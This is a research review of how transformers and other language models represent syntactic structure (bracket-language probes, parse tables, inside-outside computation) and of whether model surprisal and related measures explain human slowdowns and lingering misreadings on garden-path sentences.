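In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) looked for stacks in one-layer transformers trained on strings of brackets. In the simplest language, one kind of bracket has to balance, as in "(())()". The others interleave two, four or six kinds, each of which has to balance only on its own, so "([)]" is valid. After each bracket, the model predicts which brackets could come next. A closing bracket can come next only if a bracket of its kind is open.

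The researchers trained probes to recover how many brackets of each kind were open, which is the depth of that kind's stack. Even linear probes were accurate, whereas control probes trained on randomised depths were not. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, lists the selectivity of some of the linear probes, which ranges from 48.8 percentage points with one kind of bracket to 85.8 for one of the stacks in the language with six. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that more kinds make the task easier because each depth changes less often.

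This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, where the random labels follow a rule that a probe can memorise. As Singh describes it, the control probe is trained on scrambled depths but scored on its accuracy on the true ones, so it can hardly do well.

Tiwari and colleagues did not test whether the models use depth. Singh did, by removing the probe's main direction $w$ (a vector of length 1) from the hidden state:

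$$h' = h - \lambda\,(w \cdot h)\,w$$

The share of strings with every prediction correct fell to almost zero with $\lambda = 1$, while removing random directions had no effect. Accuracy at single positions fell less. The whole-string measure is very sensitive. If each prediction were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, only 0.5% of strings with 50 brackets would have no errors.

Singh removed the direction only from the final hidden states, just before a linear layer turns them into predictions. That layer has to mark ")" as possible exactly when the depth is above zero. Any accurate model therefore needs a direction in its final hidden state that separates depth zero from greater depths, and a depth probe will probably find something close to it. The experiment confirms that the output depends on depth, but not how the model computes the depth.

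### From depth to contents

A parser needs the contents of its stack as well as the depth. The stacks [ROOT, left, the] and [ROOT, left, party] have the same depth, but only the second contains a possible subject for "went".

If different kinds of bracket have to nest properly, so that "([)]" is invalid, a model has to know the kind of the most recent unclosed bracket to predict which closing bracket is allowed. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* examines two-layer models of such languages, with 20 to 40 kinds of bracket. At a closing bracket, the second layer put about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Masking that connection lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while masking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

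Linear probes could also recover depth from these models, but removing the depth direction from the hidden states had almost no effect on accuracy. This doesn't contradict Singh's result, because the two tasks require different information. Accuracy here measures only whether the model closes the right kind of bracket, whereas depth matters for other predictions, such as whether the string can end. Probe directions seem to help the model find the matching bracket, since removing them from the attention queries and keys reduced attention to that bracket by 0.78 to 0.89.

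The models thus seem to look up the top of the stack when it is needed, rather than carry the stack's contents forward from token to token. Models with the same design behaved similarly on template sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject despite up to three distracting nouns. Masking the connection from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the other layer carried part of the information.

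A bracket string has only one analysis, however, so these results have no bearing on whether a model can hold two.

### Probing for a table

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on grammars designed to be ambiguous. The main grammars produce strings hundreds of symbols long from a three-symbol alphabet, so a short stretch can often belong to several kinds of phrase. The models usually completed these strings correctly.

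Linear probes recovered the phrases that contain each symbol. On the hardest grammar, accuracy was 100% for the smallest phrases and 85.9% for the largest, compared with 71.3% and 68.6% for an untrained model. The hidden states at and next to the last symbol of a phrase were enough to identify the phrase, so the information was also where a parse table would need it.

The attention patterns are also consistent with a parse table. To combine two adjacent phrases, a model at the end of the second has to attend to the end of the first. Attention between such pairs of phrase ends was stronger, even after the researchers subtracted the average effect of distance.

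Allen-Zhu and Li regard this as strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming. But they probed only for phrases in the correct tree, which they call the backbone of the table. A parser with a single stack would build the same phrases if it always chose correctly. A parse table differs because it also contains spans that could form a phrase but do not belong to the final tree.

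There is some indirect evidence for such entries. The symbols a left-to-right model has read by the end of a phrase often don't determine whether the phrase ends there, yet the hidden state at the last symbol already identifies the phrase. The model may therefore store candidate phrases before later symbols confirm them. Probing for candidates that later symbols rule out would test this directly.

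Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues came closer to such a test. They trained models to fill in masked words in text from a probabilistic grammar of English, then used probes to recover the inside–outside probabilities of spans, which are defined even for spans that the parse rejects. But these models read the words on both sides of the mask, so the result does not show what a left-to-right model represents partway through a sentence.

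### Inside–outside computation in stages

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied when inside-outside computation appears during training and in which layers. The artificial grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Every symbol above the lowest level expands into two or three others, which gives 1,872 possible tree shapes. GPT-2-style transformers read all but the last symbol of a sentence and predict only that symbol.

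If a sentence ends in "abc", those symbols may be one three-symbol phrase, or "a" may end an earlier phrase and "bc" may be a phrase of its own. A model that uses only "ab" to predict "c" cannot tell which. Parley estimates its average surprisal, in nats, as

$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2$$

where $v = 8$ is the number of symbols and $f = 1/4$ is the share of all pairs and triples that the grammar allows. This comes to 1.21 nats. A model that knows the phrase has three symbols avoids the second term and reaches 0.69 nats.

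All the test sentences have 27 symbols because every expansion in them replaces one symbol with three. During training, the models' surprisal on these sentences fell in steps. At each step after the first, linear probes could recover another phrase.

| Stage | Information used for the prediction | Newly recoverable phrase | Training step examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | the two preceding symbols | none | 1,024 |
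| 1b | also, that the last phrase has three symbols | symbols 22–24 | 16,384 |
| 2 | two levels of rules | symbols 19–21 | 262,144 |
| 3 | all three levels | symbols 1–9 | 2,097,152 |

The fully trained models had encoded information about the largest of these phrases by the middle layers. The second half of the network then gradually improved the prediction of the last symbol. Parley interprets the two halves as an inside pass and an outside pass. The pattern appeared in both 6-layer and 12-layer models.

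Models trained on a single tree shape did not divide the computation in this way. Three layers were enough, and each added one level of the grammar. Three-layer models trained on varied shapes never reached the best possible surprisal, even after about ten million training steps. The extra computation therefore seems to be needed to work out the tree's shape.

Unlike ordinary language models, these models are trained to predict only the last symbol. A next-word predictor would need something like an outside pass at every word. Parley also chose a level of ambiguity at which parts of a sentence are ambiguous but the grammar as a whole leaves only one tree shape. The model can therefore resolve the ambiguity before it makes its only prediction, whereas after "When the band left the party" both readings are still possible. As in the earlier study, Parley probed for phrases in the correct tree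 and did no interventions.

### What transformers can express

In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) studied which languages a transformer could recognise in principle, where recognising a language means deciding whether any given string belongs to it. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise every context-free language. The researchers therefore let the model repeat some of its layers and use blank tokens as working memory.

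For a string of $N$ symbols, about $\log N$ repetitions and on the order of $N^6$ blank tokens are enough for any context-free language. If no string has more than one tree, about $(\log N)^2$ repetitions and on the order of $N^3$ blank tokens are enough. For 20 symbols, ignoring constant factors, these bounds come to 64 million blank tokens in the first case and 8,000 in the second.

The general algorithm needs so many resources because it finishes so quickly. It repeatedly cuts a tree into pieces of roughly equal size, which produces phrases with a gap in them. Such a phrase has four endpoints, so there are about $N^4$ of them, and the algorithm considers about $N^2$ ways to divide each one. These figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that ambiguity requires this many resources.

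In experiments with at most $N$ blank tokens, the additions modestly raised the best accuracy, from 83% to 87% for nested brackets of two kinds and from 67% to 75% for logical formulas with the operators written last. Jerad and colleagues note that a transformer may be able to express an algorithm without learning it in training.

The fixed-depth limit applies to strings of any length, but real sentences are short. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* that natural language rarely nests deeply. They construct transformers for grammars of limited depth, with a number of layers proportional to that depth. But their criterion requires only that the model give almost no probability to impossible next words, so a model could meet it and still weight two possible parses wrongly.

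### From artificial grammars to English

An exact table for English would not fit into an ordinary model. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues calculated that, for a treebank grammar with 1,600 symbols and sentences of 25 words, their construction needs 1,600 attention heads per layer and hidden states with 80,000 numbers. BERT has 12 heads per layer and hidden states with 768 numbers. An approximate version with 15 heads and 1,000 numbers, which tracks only the most frequent symbols, scored 68 on a standard measure of parsing accuracy, against 76 for the exact algorithm. A rough table is therefore feasible, at least for a model that reads whole sentences.

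Parsing English may require less than parsing these artificial grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from English text, because neighbouring words usually reveal what kind of phrase they form. They designed their own grammars to rule out such shortcuts. A model trained on real text can also use the meanings of words and the kinds of phrases that particular verbs tend to take, which the artificial symbols don't provide.

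A model can learn a shortcut even when an exact method exists. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on outputs from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose outputs depend on a hidden state that changes over time. Exact prediction uses all past outputs, but the transformer learned to predict from only a window of recent ones.

The lookup mechanism seems more likely to carry over than the full table, since it appeared with both brackets and simple English templates and needs only attention to the right earlier word. The clause-end detectors that Hanna and Mueller found in Pythia are compatible with a table, because they also respond at points that later words rule out as clause ends. But a table entry also records where its span began, which a detector that marks only the end does not.

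## Parsers with a fixed number of parses

Researchers cannot set the number of parses in GPT-2, so Timkey and colleagues varied it in models with explicit parses. They wanted to test one explanation for why garden-path sentences slow people down far more than the surprisal of language models predicts.

### How much readers slow down

*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) measured how long 2,000 people took to read each word of such sentences. Participants pressed a key to reveal one word at a time. In each set of sentences, the disambiguating word and the two words after it were the same for all three ambiguities. Each person read only four garden-path sentences of each type, so they had little chance to get used to them. The slowdown relative to an unambiguous control was largest one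 word after the disambiguating word (at "relatively" in the examples below).

| Ambiguity | Example | Slowdown | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" | 202 ms | 179–224 ms |
| NP/Z | "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" | 150 ms | 117–184 ms |
| NP/S | "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" | 64 ms | 34–92 ms |

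Over the disambiguating word and the next two words together, the MV/RR slowdown is more than 300 ms.

If surprisal alone determines reading difficulty, each extra bit should cost the same time in a garden-path sentence as in an ordinary one. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated the cost of a bit from 40 ordinary sentences that the same people read. The predicted slowdown at word $i$ is then

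$$\Delta T_i = \sum_{k=0}^{3} \beta_k \, \Delta S_{i-k}$$

where $\Delta S$ is a word's extra surprisal in the ambiguous version. Earlier words are included because a difficult word often slows the reading of the words after it. For GPT-2, the rates $\beta_0$ to $\beta_3$ were 1.12, 1.12, 0.58 and 0.24 ms per bit.

Timkey and colleagues simplify this to about 2 ms per bit. GPT-2's surprisal over the three words is about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous MV/RR sentences than in the controls, so the predicted slowdown is 8 ms, nearly 40 times smaller than the observed one. GPT-2's predictions also do not reliably distinguish the three ambiguities.

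One possible cause is that language models keep more parses available than people do. The disambiguating word would be much more surprising to a reader who has already dropped the correct parse than to a model that still gives that parse a small weight.

### A language model with explicit parses

Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with recurrent neural network grammars (RNNGs), the type of model that Futrell and colleagues had compared with LSTMs. An RNNG builds a phrase-structure tree through a sequence of actions, each of which opens a phrase, generates the next word, or closes a phrase. A neural network computes the probability of each action from the words and actions so far, so each parse has its own probabilities for the next word. Because these probabilities depend on the whole partial parse, different parses cannot share entries as they do in a parse table, and averaging exactly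 over all of them is impractical.

The model therefore averages over only the $k$ parses that survive word-synchronous beam search, which Eisape and colleagues also used with their action probes. In this model, unlike in GPT-2, these parses determine the word probabilities.

Suppose "The girl fed the lamb" has three parses. In the first, the girl feeds the lamb (weight 0.6). The second is the same but with a modifier still to come after "the lamb" (0.3). In the third, somebody feeds the lamb to the girl (0.1). If these parses give probabilities of 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.2 to "remained", the word's surprisal depends on $k$ as follows.

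| Parses kept | Probability of "remained" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00020 | 12.3 bits |
| 2 | 0.00017 | 12.6 bits |
| 3 | 0.02015 | 5.6 bits |

Two parses can thus belong to the same reading, so a parser that keeps several parses may still have committed to one reading.

The experiment used 12 values of $k$ from 1 to 1,000. Timkey and colleagues trained 20 models, five for each combination of two corpora and two parsing strategies. One corpus had 42 million words. The other, BabyLM, had 100 million, roughly the amount of language a child encounters, and included child-directed speech, subtitles, stories and Wikipedia articles. An automatic parser supplied the trees. It scored 0.95 on a standard measure of parsing accuracy, and the best group of models scored 0.92.

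The two strategies differ in how early they open a phrase. For "The girl", a top-down parser opens the noun phrase before "The", and a left-corner parser opens it after "The". In the reduced relative reading of an MV/RR sentence, "The girl" is part of a larger noun phrase, "The girl fed the lamb", which a top-down parser has to open before the first word. If the parser keeps only a few parses, it may drop that reading well before "fed". Timkey and colleagues left out bottom-up parsers, which wait for the end of a phrase, because their partial parses would not distinguish the two readings of MV/RR and NP/S sentences before the disambiguating word.

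### Removing or guaranteeing the correct reading

The value of $k$ does not fully control which readings survive. Even with 1,000 parses, often none of them fit the correct reading. Timkey and colleagues therefore added two conditions that control the readings directly.

In the forced garden path condition, the average for each ambiguous sentence includes only those of its 1,000 parses that have the initially preferred reading. This gives an upper bound on the effect of losing the correct reading. The condition differs from keeping a single parse because many parses share the wrong reading.

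In the fully parallel condition, the researchers made sure that the parser had the correct reading, though it could still give that reading a low weight. For "Because the suspect changed the file deserved further investigation", they replaced "changed" with "died", which cannot take an object, and ran the search again. They then put "changed" back into the resulting trees, recalculated the probabilities, and added these trees to the original 1,000.

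They converted surprisal to reading time as Huang and colleagues did, with separate rates for each model and each value of $k$. The two added conditions used the rates for $k = 1{,}000$.

### Results for different numbers of parses

Keeping fewer parses increased the garden-path effect in surprisal. The effect was generally largest with two to ten parses, then shrank and levelled off as $k$ grew. It was also larger in the forced condition than in the fully parallel one. Before the disambiguating word, the correct reading had a lower relative probability when the parser kept fewer parses, as the hypothesis predicts.

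However, the effect was smallest when the parser kept only one parse. That parse was usually poor in both the ambiguous sentence and the control, so the disambiguating word had high surprisal in both, and most of it cancelled out when one surprisal was subtracted from the other.

The effects, converted to milliseconds, were far smaller than the human slowdowns for all three ambiguities, with both strategies and every number of parses. Even in the forced condition, they were orders of magnitude too small. The models trained on the smaller corpus gave much the same results.

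For ordinary sentences, however, surprisal predicted reading times better as $k$ increased, with little improvement beyond about 25 parses. If people had one fixed limit on the number of parses, the same value of $k$ should give both the best predictions for ordinary sentences and the largest garden-path effects.

### Why the number of parses is not enough

The forced condition is the strongest evidence that multiplicity is not the whole cause. It leaves the parser with no correct reading, which is the most any limit on parses could do. A different search method would change which parses the parser keeps, but not how probable "remained" is under each. In these parsers, that probability is too high even under the wrong reading, where "remained" is ungrammatical.

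In Hale's parser, which uses a strict grammar, a word that no surviving parse allows has zero probability and therefore infinite surprisal, whereas an RNNG gives every word some probability under every parse. The experiment thus rules out a limit on parses as a sufficient explanation for parsers with this kind of soft prediction. Such a limit could still be sufficient in a model that excludes ungrammatical words more firmly.

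Such a model would have to be extreme, though, because at 2 ms per bit, a slowdown of 300 ms requires 150 extra bits. A model that assigned equal probability to all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give each one a surprisal of only 15.6 bits.

Ungrammaticality also seems to slow readers less than recovering from a garden path does. Huang and colleagues found that an agreement error, as in "the doctors stops", slowed readers by 57 ms, compared with 202 ms for MV/RR sentences. No alternative parse makes the sentence with the agreement error grammatical, so readers may simply treat the error as a typing mistake. After a garden path, readers can find the correct structure, and may spend much of the extra time doing so. A limit on the number of parses could still contribute to the slowdown by making this search necessary, but surprisal would not include the time the search takes.

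The hypothesis claims that language models hold more parses than people, and that this causes the mismatch. The experiment tests only the second claim, and only in parsers where researchers can control the number of parses. It does not measure how many parses a transformer holds. Researchers cannot estimate GPT-2's number by finding the RNNG with the most similar garden-path effect, because the models also differ in their training data and in how they compute word probabilities.

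### Training surprisal to match reading times

The conclusion that surprisal cannot explain garden-path effects depends on the models tested so far. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, asked whether any neural language model could produce surprisals that match the human slowdowns. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected, by minimising

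$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{d \in B} \big(T_d - \hat{T}_d\big)^2 + \lambda \, \|\beta - \beta_0\|^2$$

Here $T_d$ is the measured reading time of word $d$ in a batch $B$, and $\hat{T}_d$ is the time predicted from surprisal, word length, frequency and position. The second term keeps the regression coefficients $\beta$, which include the reading time added per bit of surprisal, close to their original values $\beta_0$. Without this term, the model could lower the surprisal of ordinary words, which would raise the time per bit and inflate the predicted slowdown.

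They repeated the training 23 times, each time testing on one held-out pair of sentences per ambiguity. The training and test sentences had no ambiguous verbs or critical-region words in common. The table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 predicted at the word after the disambiguating word.

| Ambiguity | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all three types | Fine-tuned on this type only |
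|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% | 67% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% | 73% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% | 54% |

The fine-tuned model also ranked the three ambiguities in the same order as humans do, and models of all three sizes predicted reading times in ordinary text better after fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning made word prediction worse. For the smallest model, perplexity on one collection of stories rose from 53 to 80, while accuracy on the grammatical test BLiMP fell only from 82% to 80%.

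Fine-tuning on one ambiguity also helped with the others, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a penalty for a missing "that", comma or "who was". After training on MV/RR sentences alone, the predicted slowdown rose from 10 to 52 ms for NP/S sentences and from 18 to 49 ms for NP/Z sentences. The resulting predictions are nearly equal, although people find NP/Z sentences much harder, so the model may have learned a general penalty for unexpected verbs.

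Yoshida and colleagues also checked whether their method could reproduce every kind of reading difficulty. They fine-tuned the models on relative clauses such as "the reporter that the senator attacked". Researchers usually attribute the slow reading of "attacked" to memory. The best model captured only 22% of that effect. Still, they worry that surprisal theory becomes impossible to refute if any training method is allowed, and they suggest restricting the methods or the data, for example by limiting training to the amount of text a person encounters.

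They did not examine what fine-tuning changed inside the models. A fine-tuned model might hold fewer parses, give the correct one less weight, or keep its parses unchanged and alter only the final word probabilities. Comparing subject and object features before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these possibilities.

#### Reading on and looking back

Eye-tracking data make it less likely that better-calibrated surprisal is a complete explanation. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading the same garden-path sentences and compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates, including some from RNNGs with 1 to 1,000 parses. The table shows averages over the three ambiguities. Its last column gives GPT-2's prediction for the first measure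 and the largest prediction from any type of model for the other two.

| Extra difficulty in ambiguous sentences | Word | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then move on | disambiguating | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| | next | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in looking back | disambiguating | 92% | 8% |
| | next | 102% | 21% |
| Time before moving past the word, after looking back | disambiguating | 313 ms | 29 ms |
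| | next | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal roughly predicts the delay when people read on, but not how often they look back or how long they then spend rereading. The number of parses in the RNNGs made little difference. Even with a generous estimate of how much each bit of surprisal slows reading, predicting the lower bound of the 584 ms effect would take about 34 extra bits, but the highest surprisal of any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits.

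These results pose a problem for the fine-tuned models. If each bit of surprisal still adds about the same reading time after fine-tuning, the extra surprisal must have grown roughly tenfold for MV/RR sentences and four- to fivefold for the other two types. The original GPT-2 already comes close to predicting the delay when people read on without looking back, so the fine-tuned models would probably predict too long a delay. The key-press data used for fine-tuning cannot show this, because participants could not look back and any recovery had to happen before the next key press. Testing the fine-tuned models on the eye-tracking data would show whether they overestimate the delay.

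### Measuring the change in structure

Zhou and colleagues replace word surprisal with a measure of how far a word changes the probabilities of possible sentence structures. They call it syntactic belief update:

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log_2 \sum_{t} p(t) \left(\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

The sum runs over all dependency trees $t$, with probability $q(t)$ before the word and $p(t)$ after it. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the update becomes the first of the two terms in the surprisal decomposition. Higher values of $\alpha$ emphasize the most probable trees more. For example, if the probabilities of two parses change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, the update is 0.74 bits as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and 1.47 bits at $\alpha = 2$. In "The dog chased the table", the last word is surprising but hardly changes the structure, so the update is small.

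Their parser receives a mask for each word still to come, much as the participants saw a row of dashes. The masks indicate the length of the sentence, so the parser can assign probabilities to complete trees from the start. A sentence of eight words has about 2.1 million possible trees, but the parser can compute the required sums from the determinant of a matrix without listing every tree.

Zhou and colleagues first estimated the slowdown per bit from the garden-path sentences and their controls. Even when fitted to these sentences, all the measures underestimated the human slowdowns to some degree, and only syntactic belief update ranked the three ambiguities correctly. Surprisal predicted about the same slowdown for MV/RR as for NP/S. In a stricter test, they estimated the slowdown per bit from ordinary sentences, as in the RNNG experiment. Syntactic belief update then predicted smaller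 slowdowns, but they were still larger than surprisal's and in the right order.

Part of the shortfall may come from the parser. In a preliminary check, its probabilities after the disambiguating word were shifted strongly towards the correct structure, and the predictions no longer fell short for NP/S and MV/RR sentences. This is weak support for the measure, because the extra reading time per bit was again estimated from the garden-path sentences themselves.

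The measure also did not explain why some sentences are harder than others of the same type. Sentences of the same type have nearly the same structures before and after the disambiguating word, so their updates are similar. The results depend on how the trees are drawn. In early trials, standard Universal Dependencies trees often failed to match the human pattern, and the published results use a variant.

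The parser gives every possible tree some probability, so its larger predictions do not come from a limit on the number of parses. However, higher values of $\alpha$ matched the human slowdowns better, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this could be because readers do not keep unlikely parses.

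## What remains of the rejected parse after disambiguation

When a word rules out a parse in Hale's parser, the probability of that parse drops to zero and it has no further effect. A transformer has no equivalent step, because the hidden states from before the disambiguating word don't change and later tokens can still attend to them. Researchers have looked for effects of the rejected parse in models' answers to questions about a garden-path sentence and in the text models produce after one.

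### Features behind the answers

Hanna and Mueller wrote two questions for each of their sentences. For "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the questions would be "Did the boy smile?" (yes) and "Did the boy feed the chicken?" (no, because somebody fed the chicken to the boy). Pythia-70m scored 50%, no better than giving the same answer every time. Gemma-2-2b answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions correctly.

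Gemma's score of 70.9% on the 24 NP/Z sentences, with two questions each, is 34 correct answers out of 48. It could reach that score by answering all 24 "yes" questions but only 10 of the 24 "no" questions correctly, so it may still have accepted the misreading of most sentences. The paper does not give separate scores for the two kinds of question.

Hanna and Mueller then looked for the features behind Gemma's answers, using the method they had applied to its next-word preferences. If Gemma repaired its first parse, the answers should depend on the subject and object detectors that had influenced those preferences. If it reanalysed the sentence as people are thought to, the answers should depend on new syntactic features.

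Hanna and Mueller found little sign that Gemma reused its earlier features or used new syntactic ones to answer the questions. The number of features shared by the two circuits, divided by the number in at least one of them, was 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. One shared feature among 500 would give 0.2%. The most influential features for the questions were mostly unrelated to syntax and favoured "Yes" or "No". Some of those favouring "Yes" were active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma does not repair its earlier parse. They consider its behaviour closer to reanalysis because it does not reuse the old features, but different from human reanalysis because the new features are not syntactic.

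The circuits give only limited support for this conclusion. Gemma's next-word circuits reproduce less than a quarter of its preference, so the comparison leaves out most of what determines that preference. The paper gives no such score for the question circuits. The two tasks also need different outputs, so their circuits would differ to some extent even if both tasks relied on the same parse. For example, a feature that favours "Yes" does not help to choose between a comma and "was". A parse could also influence the answer through many features that each fall below the threshold.

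Hanna and Mueller also switched off the ten features that most favoured each reading in the next-word task. For both NP/S and NP/Z, this changed the total score by at most one question. Features from the MV/RR circuit had more effect on the NP/Z questions. Switching off the ten that most favoured the garden-path reading raised accuracy from 70.9% to 79.2%, and switching off the ten that most opposed it lowered accuracy to 60.4%. (The paper's text calls the second change an increase, but its table shows a decrease.) Both changes are in the direction expected if syntactic features affect the answers, but each amounts to only four or five questions.

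### Misreading or inference

After reading "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader may wrongly answer yes to "Did Bill hunt the deer?" because of a sensible guess rather than a leftover parse, since Bill is hunting and there is a deer nearby. *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) therefore used a control, "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", in which "the deer" cannot be the object of "hunted". Only the extra "yes" answers in the garden-path version count as evidence of a lingering misparse. A longer ambiguous stretch, as in "the deer that was brown and graceful", made full reanalysis less likely, which guessing alone would not explain.

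In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and language models the same questions about the misreading. They counted "yes" as an error, although they acknowledge that the accurate answer for "hunted" is "not necessarily". Averaged over all versions of the sentences, people answered 37.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 95.4% of simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 78% on the questions about the misreading.

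Inference seems to account for many of the human errors. "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" has no garden path, yet when the object was plausible, as "the deer" is here, people were not reliably more accurate on this order than on the garden-path order ($p = 0.065$). Clause order had a clear effect with verbs like "washed". "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" means the boy washed himself, so "no" is the right answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?"

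Paraphrases are less open to this kind of inference. Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence in two, for example into "The man hunted" and "The deer ran into the woods". When the original had no garden path, almost all the models kept "deer" out of the hunting sentence more than 90% of the time, but every model did worse on garden-path sentences. Both versions contained the same words, so the difference must have come from the order in which the model read them.

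Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, questioned four models after each part of a sentence. All four still favoured the misreading after the disambiguating verb. The researchers also applied structural probes to two of the models to check whether the tree changed from the object reading to the correct one. For GPT-2, the tree had changed by the end of the sentence in 16.7% of the 24 sentences, and in 50% when a comma followed the first verb. The change of tree that Eisape and colleagues illustrated with a single pair therefore often does not occur. However, Li's sentences were harder for the probe because a phrase like "that was brown and graceful" separated the subject from its verb, and structural probes tend to link nearby words.

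People can retain a misreading even after they build the correct structure. *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013) tracked readers' eye movements on sentences that began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself". "Himself" clashes with "David's mother" only if the reader has made her the subject of "gave". Readers built that structure after the garden path, but a second experiment showed that the rejected meaning interfered with their reading of the next sentence. Slattery and colleagues concluded that readers build a complete new parse without fully erasing the old one.

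### Measuring the effect on the next sentence

A rejected parse can also affect what people write or say next. People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, a tendency psychologists call structural priming. In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences* (2006), Roger van Gompel and colleagues asked people to finish fragments like "While the nurse washed" just after reading a garden-path sentence. In their first experiment, 33.6% of the completions gave the verb an object, compared with 29.1% after a version of the sentence with a disambiguating comma.

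Ding adapted this experiment for 24 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. The model reads a prime, such as a garden-path sentence, followed by a target beginning from another set that shares no content word with it. The main measure compares two ways of placing a comma in the target:

$$L = \log P(\textit{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\textit{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

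Both probabilities are conditional on the prime. A higher $L$ means a stronger preference for "the baby" as the object of "washed".

Comparing $L$ after the garden-path sentence with $L$ after its comma version would not isolate the rejected parse, because a missing comma could make the model more likely to omit the next comma. Ding therefore made the same comparison with a verb that cannot take an object. The values of $L$ in the table are invented.

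| Prime | $L$ |
|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 1.5 |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | 0.3 |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | 0.6 |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | 0.1 |
| While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | 1.8 |

The contrast is a difference between two differences:

$$A_L = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}})$$

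With these numbers, the contrast is $(1.5 - 0.6) - (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.7$. Removing the comma raises $L$ by 1.2 after "hunted" and by 0.5 after "slept". The difference of 0.7, which Ding calls the residue, requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, which are the conditions for the garden path. In the last prime, "the deer" really is the object. Using 1.8 in place of 1.5 gives a contrast of 1.0, so the rejected object has 70% of the effect of a real one.

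In the experiment, the residue averaged 0.72 nats over the 22 models tested on the main set of 93 sentence families. This is 76% of the effect of a real object and roughly doubles the odds of attaching the noun as an object. The residue was positive in all 22 models and reliably so in 21. The median was 0.36 nats on 48 held-out families and 1.05 nats on the sentences of Christianson and colleagues. There was no simple trend with model size. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters had a residue of 1.16 nats, while Llama-3.1-70B had 0.52.

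Ding chose this contrast after looking at results from the first two models, so the held-out sentences and the predictions recorded before later experiments are important evidence.

### Controls for commas and word strings

The contrast could still arise if the model infers a more specific punctuation habit, that the writer omits commas after verbs that can take objects. To test this, Ding used primes like "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which keep the verb and the missing comma, but "they" cannot be an object. When these primes replaced the comma versions, the contrast was 0.47 nats, about two-thirds of the original 0.72. Most of the original contrast therefore requires a noun phrase that could be an object. Ding attributes the rest to the object that the model expects after "hunted".

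Another possibility is that the string "hunted the deer" primes "washed the baby" regardless of the sentence's grammar. The same string occurs in "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", but there the verb is passive and cannot take "the deer" as its object. The median effect with such sentences was only 12% of the ordinary residue, but it was larger in some of the stronger models, reaching 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than 50% in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In those models, a substantial part of the residue may come from a local pattern of words rather than a parse of the whole prefix.

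The effect also appeared in generated text. Ding had 12 models complete fragments like "While the nurse washed", and the corresponding contrast in the share of completions with an object averaged 5.0 percentage points. The simpler comparison, garden path against comma, did not reproduce the human result. Ding had predicted a positive difference but found a reliable one in only 4 of the 12 models. In Llama-3.1-70B, garden-path primes lowered the share of completions with an object by 17.6 points.

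This happened because the models sometimes imitated the prime and wrote their own garden-path sentence without a comma. Up to 29% of completions were such sentences, and each counted as having no object after the first verb. When Ding excluded them, the simple difference was positive in all 12 models. Participants in the human study spoke their completions aloud, so punctuation could not have had the same effect.

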